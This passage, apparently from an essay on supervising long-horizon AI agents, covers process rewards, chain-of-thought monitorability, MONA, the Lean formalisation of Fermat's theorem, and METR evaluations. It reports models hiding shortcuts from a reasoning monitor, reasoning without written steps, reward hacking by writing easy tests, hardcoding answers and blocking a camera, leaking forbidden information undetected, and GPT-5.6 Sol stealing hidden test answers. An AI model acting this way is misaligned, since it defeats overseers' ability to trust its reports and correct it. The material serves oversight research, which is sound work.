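If six of eight continuations succeed from step three but only one of eight succeeds from step four, step four is probably a mistake. Using these scores as rewards raised a small model's accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0% on the competition problems and from 77.9% to 84.1% on the primary-school ones. Luo, Liu and colleagues at Google (2024) needed fewer checks in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. They started in the middle of a solution and halved the range each time, which finds the first mistake in a 32-step solution in about five checks. They produced 1.5 million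 step labels.

Scoring by continuations brings back the need for a known final answer, because somebody has to count how many continuations reach it. The method therefore cannot label steps in a task whose result nobody can check. It would also not help with outcome delay. To score the choice of a roaster in the coffee business this way, the company would have to finish the plan eight times and wait to see how customers responded.

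The score also doesn't quite measure correctness. A wrong step can score well if the model later repairs the mistake or reaches the right answer by luck, and a sound step can score badly if most continuations from it fail. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that reward models trained on such scores were worse at locating mistakes than those trained on human labels or on an AI judge's verdicts.

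Other developers dropped step labels. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) trained the model in *DeepSeek-R1* by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and a tidy format. The score of a first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also tried reward models that grade each step, but reported that the attempt was unsuccessful. It found that steps were hard to define and hard to check, and it expected a model trained against such a reward model to exploit the reward model's errors.

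This success is weak evidence against step labels for long-horizon tasks. The problems came with answer keys, so outcome labels were available immediately without human judgment, and splitting the problems into steps could not have made feedback faster.

### Steps that a model does not write down

People can grade a model's steps only if the model writes them down, and the grades are meaningful only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. There used to be a good reason to expect models to write their steps down, even if not faithfully. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so for a long enough chain of reasoning it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Irving, Jenner and colleagues (2025) used this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to propose that developers watch the written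 reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

Models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without any written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

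A labeller grading such a solution would see an answer but no steps. A model doing a task that takes days rather than forty minutes presumably has to write something down, but it may record only a few results, each reached through reasoning that would take a person half an hour.

OpenAI expects this to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and his co-authors found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over its written reasoning. Both abilities make it easier for a model to hide something, but they don't prove that it does.

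Grading the reasoning can make it less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

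If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change in its writing. This was one small run and not part of any released model, but the mechanism is simple, since a model can avoid a penalty on what it writes by writing something else.

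That creates a conflict for anyone who wants to train on step labels. Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, but avoiding such penalties also rules out negative labels on reasoning steps. Developers can still grade a finished solution if they need it to be correct but don't need it to describe how the model found it. Mathematical proofs meet this condition, because a proof's validity does not depend on how it was found.

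### Splitting a proof into lemmas

Checking a hard proof takes people a long time. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$, $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians spent two months checking it before a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to close the gap, with help from Richard Taylor. The published proof is 129 pages long.

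A computer can check a proof if somebody first rewrites it in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. This rewriting, called formalisation, is slow because a formal proof cannot skip any steps. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, funded from 2024 to 2029. In August 2026, according to its developer Anthropic, the AI model Claude completed a formalisation in 11 days.

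Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory that built it, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The plan was now stored outside any one agent's memory, and every agent could see which statements still needed a proof.

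Each unit on the platform is a card, which holds one theorem statement and, once Lean has accepted it, a proof. A proof may rely on other cards, called its children. If card $P$ has children $Q_1$ to $Q_k$, Lean checks that

$$Q_1 \text{ and } Q_2 \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } Q_k \;\Rightarrow\; P$$

It can check this before anyone has proved the children. A standard first step towards Fermat's theorem shows how. Every whole number $n$ above 2 is divisible either by 4 or by an odd prime. Call that divisor $k$ and write $n = mk$. Then $a^n + b^n = c^n$ is the same equation as

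$$(a^m)^k + (b^m)^k = (c^m)^k$$

so a counterexample for $n$ would also give one for $k$. The theorem therefore follows from two children, the case of exponent 4 and the case of odd primes. The first is old and fairly easy, and the second contains almost all the difficulty.

The agents split the hard case following Wiles's argument. A counterexample would give an unusual curve, the Frey curve. One branch of the tree proves that this curve matches a type of function called a modular form. Other branches prove that it would then also match a simpler kind of modular form, and none of that kind exist. Each branch divides further, down to statements that an agent can prove directly from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean.

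Unlike the book tree, this one changed as the work went on. An agent could replace a statement that turned out to be too hard, and on the seventh day the agents rearranged part of the tree. Their estimates of difficulty were often wrong. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a step that the agents had expected to take weeks. Claude finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

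The agents also wrote false statements. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma based on a general argument, and a second reviewer found a counterexample by calculating a specific case. Such mistakes waste work but cannot make the theorem wrong, because a false lemma has no proof for Lean to accept.

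On the evening of the eleventh day, the agents proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked one card after another as proved, up to the theorem itself. The final tree contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. People had written the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities.

### What the checker guarantees

If Lean passes a card, the card's statement follows from the statements of its children. For the whole tree to be a proof, the cards at the bottom must also rely only on the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics, and no card may depend on itself through other cards. If $P$ relies on $Q$ and $Q$ relies on $P$, both can pass separately although nobody has proved either.

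Prove2Me checked cards one at a time, so the mark on the top card did not yet show that the whole proof was correct. The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built them as one Lean project. The build would have failed if any card had lacked a proof or used an axiom beyond Lean's usual three. Recombining the cards requires only this build, which takes just under six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

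The guarantee depends on the checker working properly. In September 2026 a security company found a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1, according to Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A second checker with separately written code helps protect against such bugs, because two programs are less likely to share a fault. After checking its proof in Lean, Anthropic also ran it through nanoda, a reimplementation of Lean's core in another programming language, and nanoda accepted every part.

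A checker like this can also supply labels for training. Google DeepMind trained its system AlphaProof by reinforcement learning in Lean, rewarding proofs that passed. The checker gives exact feedback without an answer key or human judging.

### What people still had to judge

Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. If a theorem assumes a condition that no number can meet, such as $n > 2$ and $n < 2$, it is trivially true, and Lean accepts a proof of a few words. Definitions can cause the same problem. If a file defined "modular" so loosely that every curve qualified, the theorem that a particular curve is modular would be easy to prove but worthless.

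For Fermat's theorem this danger is small, because the final statement uses only positive integers, addition and powers. A tool called comparator confirmed that the proved statement was identical to one in a reference file that used only Mathlib's definitions. The same build also derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem. A person therefore only has to read one line and trust definitions that many mathematicians already use. The agents wrote thousands of intermediate definitions, but a bad one would either have made the final step fail or had no effect on the result.

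Claude proved intermediate results by Mazur, Ribet, Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases that the argument needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Anyone who wants to use one of these results, and not only the final theorem, has to spend time judging it by reading its statement and every definition behind it.

People also had to judge whether the proof was useful as mathematics. Claude itself later judged that it is not readable as mathematics. Because the agents proved each card in isolation, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. After an update of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the files needed individual repair. The theorem is still proved, but splitting the work made the proof harder to read and maintain, and Mathlib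 would not accept the files as they stand.

Buzzard called the work an extraordinary achievement and expects the same techniques to find errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports him as also saying that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, since mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. The method does not seem to require a large laboratory, as Anthropic's researchers formalised another major result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days with three personal subscriptions to Claude.

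### Why recombination is safe here

With 29,511 steps, the formula $p^n$ would make any human method hopeless. If reviewers judged each theorem correctly 99.9% of the time, and one error spoiled the whole, the chance of a sound result would be

$$0.999^{29{,}511} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-13}$$

For a 90% chance, they could make no more than one mistake in about 280,000 judgements. Lean avoids this problem because its errors do not build up with the number of steps. Unless the checker has a bug, every step it accepts is right, however many there are.

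The way the proof is split also ensures that the parts fit together. A lemma's statement contains everything that the card above it may use, whereas a chapter summary can leave out the key that matters later. If a lemma is true but too weak for its purpose, the proof above it fails and an agent has to go back. In Lean, joining the parts is itself a proof, which would fail on a mismatch like the one between the coffee website and the roaster's contract.

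Checking takes little compute, so Lean can check every branch, whereas a debate follows only one. It therefore doesn't matter whether the agents were honest or how much of their reasoning they wrote down.

Few other tasks have a goal that can be stated exactly in one line. Programmers can prove that software meets a formal specification, and a sorting program needs only a short one, which says that the output must contain the same items as the input, in order. A payroll system's specification would have to cover tax law, employment contracts and what happens when an employee moves abroad during the year. Writing and checking it could take people as long as reviewing the program. In the coffee business, "the budget adds up" can be stated formally, but "the price is right" is a claim about what customers will do, which no set of lemmas about the plan can prove.

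## Rewarding each action before its outcome is known

An experienced manager can still say in week four whether the coffee business's price looks sensible. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Google DeepMind, relies on this kind of judgment. An overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. The agent learns from that estimate and from any immediate reward, but never from what happens later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes the method as a defence against reward hacking, but it also removes outcome delay.

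### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that brings the most reward over the rest of the task. At step $i$ the agent should pick

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the state, or situation, the agent faces at step $i$, $a$ is an action it could take, and $r(s_i, a)$ is the reward for that action. The sum adds the rewards for every later step up to the last one, $T$, where $a_j$ is the action the agent will take in state $s_j$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, and $\arg\max$ gives the action that makes the whole expression largest.

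MONA removes the sum and puts an estimate in its place:

$$a_i = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\right)$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, such as whether the new website loads. $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Without $r^A$, the agent would have no reason to survey the competition before choosing a price, since a survey brings no immediate reward.

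In a post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) contrast where foresight comes from in their method and in ordinary training. In ordinary training, the AI learns by trial and error which early actions lead to high rewards later, whether or not anybody understands why. With MONA, the overseer provides the foresight, so training encourages only steps that the overseer expected to be useful.

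### What happens to the wait

The ordinary objective for the coffee business includes the renewals in week 24, so nobody can complete the label for a pricing decision in week four until then. With MONA, the label is complete once the overseer has rated the decision and any immediate reward has arrived. The overseer can also rate an action that the agent has proposed but not yet carried out. Like any early label on the price, the rating is a forecast, and under MONA it is never corrected using the outcome.

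Judging each action can still take a long time. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission an entire research project to estimate the value of one action. The company also needs situations for the agent to practise on. To train it on decisions in week 20, someone has to supply an example of a business that has reached week 20, which could come from old records, a simulation or a plan already under way.

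### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes one undesired action and gets a high reward for it, for example by telling users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward only by combining at least two steps.

Suppose that in week three the agent writes a questionnaire, and in week 24 it sends the questionnaire to customers to measure their satisfaction. The overseer gives a balanced draft 0.6. A draft with leading questions gets 0.5, because the overseer finds it slightly less thorough but notices no trick. The balanced version would later produce a satisfaction score of 0.5, and the leading one 0.9. If later rewards count in full, the two methods value the drafts as follows:

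| Draft | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Leading | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the leading questions, even though it uses the same approval scores as MONA. So grading each step, as developers have done in mathematics, doesn't prevent multi-step hacks if training still adds up the grades. MONA favours the balanced draft even though the overseer never detected the trick, because the overseer only had to see no advantage in the leading version.

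Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of causes and effects to prove a general form of this result. An agent has an incentive to control anything that its action can influence and that can in turn influence a reward counted in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, that includes every later state and reward, but under MONA it includes only the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action it is proposing.

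The researchers think this trade-off is worthwhile because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to catch and less harmful. A single action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation, and the agent can't use earlier actions to create a situation that no human has seen before. How much this helps depends on the size of a step, since an agent has little room to hide anything in one email but plenty in the company's whole website. They therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

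The theorem concerns incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A series of steps that each look best to the overseer could still add up to a hack. The agent might also have acquired goals that training never rewarded.

### A model that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which ordinary training leads to multi-step hacking. In the one most relevant to long tasks, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. In their follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, the researchers say this environment stands in for work such as research or complex software development, where people may have to rely on the agent to specify what counts as success.

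The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the problems were short Python exercises. One asks for a function that takes the lengths of a triangle's sides and returns "True" if at least two are equal. Each attempt had two steps:

1. The model wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A second copy of Gemini checked whether the input was allowed and the expected output correct. A test scored 1 if both were right, 0.3 if one was, and 0 if neither was. The average counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the program.
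2. The model wrote the program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

The first score did not measure coverage, meaning whether the tests included enough different cases. The model could therefore write ten tests that all used triangles with two equal sides. Every test would be correct, but a program that always returned "True" would pass them all.

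Leaving aside the small penalties, the model would earn $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ over the two steps with these easy tests. If it wrote varied tests and its program passed seven of them, it would earn $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of tests with the total, so it pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA credits that choice with 0.1 in both cases.

The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and programs that exploited them. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA-trained model, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests that the model had not written. The MONA-trained model's programs improved on those tests during training, even though both methods used the same feedback and both models had tried the easy-test strategy.

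MONA did not reward thorough tests either, because the first score did not depend on coverage. The model's tests presumably stayed useful because it already tended to write reasonable ones. If an agent starts with poor habits and the overseer ignores coverage, MONA might also produce poor tests.

The model also found a single-step hack, sometimes writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer from a list. MONA doesn't discourage this because the whole hack takes place in the second step. Here, the penalty for long code outweighed the reward gained from the hack.

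The researchers had to adjust the setup before the two methods gave different results. In early versions, the model hardly ever tried to hack, and both methods produced honest behaviour. The researchers also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these exercises for training to improve it much. The results therefore show what each method does when the model can easily find a hack, but not how often that is the case in ordinary training. They also don't measure any saving in human time, because an AI supplied the ratings and each attempt had only two steps.

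In the second environment, a model was supposed to make decisions without using a certain piece of information. Ordinary training taught it to use the information without alerting a monitor, but MONA did not.

### A longer task on a small grid

The researchers used the third environment, Camera Dropbox, to study longer sequences of actions. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera pointed at it ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. However, the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole undetected.

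The honest route earns 0.92 if it takes eight moves, while the hack earns 1.80 if it takes twenty. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns the hack because the points it gains later outweigh those it loses by blocking the camera. For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from the behaviour they wanted, so an action scored well if it helped get a single box into the hole.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from data that DeepMind released for a version with a neural network. The agent trained in the ordinary way hacked 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. In another run, the researchers started with an agent that already hacked, and training with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

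The overseer in this experiment was perfect, so the researchers then added random errors to its approval. They also varied the horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards the agent learns from directly before the approval takes over. Strict MONA has a horizon of one step, while ordinary reinforcement learning has a horizon as long as the task.

As the errors grew, an agent with a short horizon failed at the task more often. A longer horizon improved performance because the agent then relied less on the approval, but too long a horizon brought back the hack. Even with large errors, the researchers found horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking. In a real project, people would have to find such horizons without being able to recognise the hack.

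A longer horizon also brings back part of the delay before the outcome is known. If the coffee agent learns from the rewards of the next four two-week subtasks, it has to wait eight weeks to get them all.

Random errors are probably easier to tolerate than a human overseer's mistakes. If an overseer consistently overrates confident language, every step pushes the agent further toward it, and the errors don't average out.

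### What the overseer may look at

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happened after the action. If the overseer waits for the satisfaction scores before rating the questionnaire, leading questions will earn a high rating, so the agent again gains from setting up a later hack. The reward is also delayed again until the outcome is known. This rules out the automatic method in *Math-Shepherd*, which rates a step by how often continuations from it succeed.

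Farquhar and colleagues tested a subtler version in the environment with the forbidden information. After the agent's first step, a separate, fixed model finished the task, and they used its result as the approval for that step. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it quickly learned to pass the forbidden information to the other model, so multi-step hacking returned even though training still covered only one step at a time.

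There are many ways to produce an approval between a pure opinion and a copy of the real result. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer rates an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help if the overseer did the rest | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts whether it would help if the agent did the rest | Misses benefits that the overseer cannot see |
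| Asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
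| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The first three don't require an outcome, so they also avoid the delay. The third is a borderline case. The paper permits prediction markets but warns about them, and the follow-up post advises against any highly accurate one, because traders bet on what will happen, not on whether anybody would want it.

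Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, later suggested one exception for agents that use a computer. He would let the overseer see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thinks this is mostly safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

### Good plans that look bad

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn strategies whose value the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer rating it in advance would probably have given it a low score.

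AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because the rules of Go define exactly who has won. In most other work, an action that people can't understand but that leads to a high score may be brilliant, or it may exploit a fault in the scoring. An overseer who can't tell the difference has to accept both kinds of action or give up both, and under MONA the overseer gives up both.

The agent can still become better than its overseer. Suppose $\pi$ is the strategy of a human expert, and the approval for each action equals the reward that the expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards. Then from every state $s$,

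$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \geq V_{\pi}(s)$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. At each step, the agent picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will do the rest. At the next step it again chooses at least as well as the expert, so the improvements can accumulate. If the approval comes from an ideal strategy instead of an expert's, MONA finds an ideal strategy too. Both results assume that the approval is exactly right, which no overseer of a six-month business plan can promise.

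The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that better monitoring would be less burdensome than MONA. They proposed MONA for systems whose reward hacking people can no longer reliably detect.

### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticised the idea before it had its current name. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), he discusses a version he learned from the writer Holden Karnofsky, in which people rate proposed steps without carrying them out. Shah later confirmed it was the same idea.

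Byrnes agrees that the method solves its intended problem. If an agent gains from some small abuse that nobody notices, ordinary training reinforces the abuse, and it can grow until people lose control of the agent. Rating actions before their consequences arrive prevents this. But he thinks the method leaves another danger in place, and that an agent trained this way might never achieve anything important.

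He is worried about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that agrees with its rewards during training but not in other situations. An agent that can think for hours before each step will learn to plan and to predict what the overseer will say. The overseer cares about the future and tends to approve actions that seem good for it, so the agent may come to care about the future too. As long as pursuing its long-term goals wins approval, training strengthens those goals instead of removing them. If the agent later finds a way to pursue them against the overseer's wishes, a correction may come too late.

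Byrnes's argument about usefulness starts with an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. An overseer who has not followed the design can't tell whether this question is vital or pointless. The agent optimises only for how the proposal looks, so she has to be able to pick out a good proposal from thousands of similar ones that would achieve nothing, rather than just confirm that a good one makes sense. Byrnes suspects she would have to redo much of the project to do this.

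If he is right, MONA replaces outcome delay with judging time. In the coffee example, twelve parts take two and a half hours each to judge, or 30 hours in all. Suppose a different overseer judges each part and must first spend as long on every earlier part as its own overseer did. The total becomes

$$2.5 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 12) = 195 \text{ hours}$$

One overseer who follows the plan from the start could keep the total near 30 hours, but might be committed to it for months.

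Byrnes also considers steps taken to find something out. In one example, an AI proposes to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about one of the rules. The overseer can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. Training would therefore favour purchases that sound informative over those that would settle the AI's own doubts.

He says the loss of capability could be infinite, because he expects future AI to learn roughly the way a human brain does. But he thought the systems of 2023 might not lose any capability.

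Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback but expect it to be smaller. Shah discussed an agent that books a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page. At the next step, the overseer sees what has happened so far and approves going back. Shah expects such an agent to waste a step sometimes but still be useful. Another participant suggested that AI debaters could compare two possible next steps for a human judge. They could point out, for instance, that one step only repeats something the agent did much earlier.

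The restaurant example answers only part of the objection, since booking a table requires far less background than designing an aeroplane. The debaters could save the judge much of the reading, but only if debate works for long projects. The experiments cannot settle the disagreement either, because two-step programming exercises and a four-by-four grid contain almost no context for an overseer to miss.

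The two sides moved closer on hidden goals. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that most common forms of reward will eventually produce agents that only pretend to cooperate. Shah agreed in the discussion of that post that an agent trained with MONA might develop long-term desires by accident, but said this supported concluding "this might happen" and not "this is doomed". Byrnes accepted the point and revised the post. He still rejects MONA, mainly because he doubts that it can produce a capable agent.

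### Uses and later work

Developers already train chatbots in a way that resembles MONA. In ordinary training from human feedback, people usually rate one reply at a time, and the model learns nothing from how the rest of the conversation goes. The follow-up post argues that this is safer than training on whole conversations. Byrnes thinks this approach has helped limit harmful behaviour so far, but he expects developers to give up some of this protection as they rely more on tasks with checkable results, because longer horizons make models more capable.

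The DeepMind researchers have not tested MONA on long, realistic tasks. When they began, they struggled to get even ordinary reinforcement learning to work with language models over many steps. By the time they discussed the paper publicly, most of the team had moved to other projects.

Heath tested whether an overseer that learns from examples can replace the perfect one in Camera Dropbox, a question that earlier work had left open. He trained two models to predict how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, respectively. The difference between the two predictions served as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

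The agent probably needed more training than the 1,536 steps it got, since the original experiments used about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task also has few chances to exploit it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned approval was safe.

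## Software agents that work for hours or days

Agents can now do far longer tasks than the short exercises in the MONA experiments. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Such an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, lets it use a computer and returns the results of its actions to it. The agent's overseer has to either judge hundreds or thousands of actions or judge a single result without knowing how the agent reached it.

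### What a time horizon measures

The working-week figure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can take the form

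$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and $\beta = 1$, a model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code might need much less time.

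METR doesn't count work as a long task if it splits easily into independent parts. A set of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand. The tasks that give a model a long time horizon are therefore among the hardest to split.

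By mid-2026, METR had few tasks long enough to measure the most capable AI models. When it enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. Only five tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit.

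The working-week figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It also included work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

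Tests on real work also suggest that the benchmark horizons are too optimistic. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside AI companies. For an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show how much a horizon depends on the kind of work, but they don't measure an error in METR's method, because the tasks differ.

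### When a final result is hard to label

Results can be hard to label even when a program scores the tasks, as it does for METR's software tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests.

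| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The middle figure is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

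Training on the automatic score would have rewarded those runs as successes. A reliable label also requires someone to look at how the agent got its result. METR runs each task six times, or about a thousand runs per model. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. The evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment and tasks break.

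An accurate result can also be a poor training label because, as with mathematics solutions, a fail doesn't show where the mistake was. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers increasingly replace it with feedback on the steps.

### Splitting the evaluation into a tree of criteria

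PaperBench, which Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025, tests whether an agent can replicate a machine-learning paper. The agent reads the paper, writes code without using the original authors' code, and submits a script that should reproduce the results. Whether the agent succeeded is hard to judge with one label, so the researchers split the question into a tree of criteria for each of 20 papers, with help from each paper's authors. The trees contain 8,316 criteria at the lowest level, about 416 per paper.

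A grader marks each of these as met or not met, and each branch then receives the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of item $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A tiny tree for an imaginary paper about a new training rule could look like this:

| Branch and weight | Criterion and weight | Met? | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
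| Code (2) | Implements the new rule (3) | Yes | 1 |
| | Loads the data as described (1) | Yes | |
| Execution (1) | Trains every model to the end (1) | Yes | 1 |
| Results (3) | The new rule beats the old one (2) | No | 1/3 |
| | Both rules improve with more data (1) | Yes | |

The total is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{6} \approx 67\%$$

The agent gets two-thirds of the marks without reproducing the paper's main finding. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure how much of the work the agent did. A reader who wants to know whether the finding holds would check the one leaf that covers it rather than the total.

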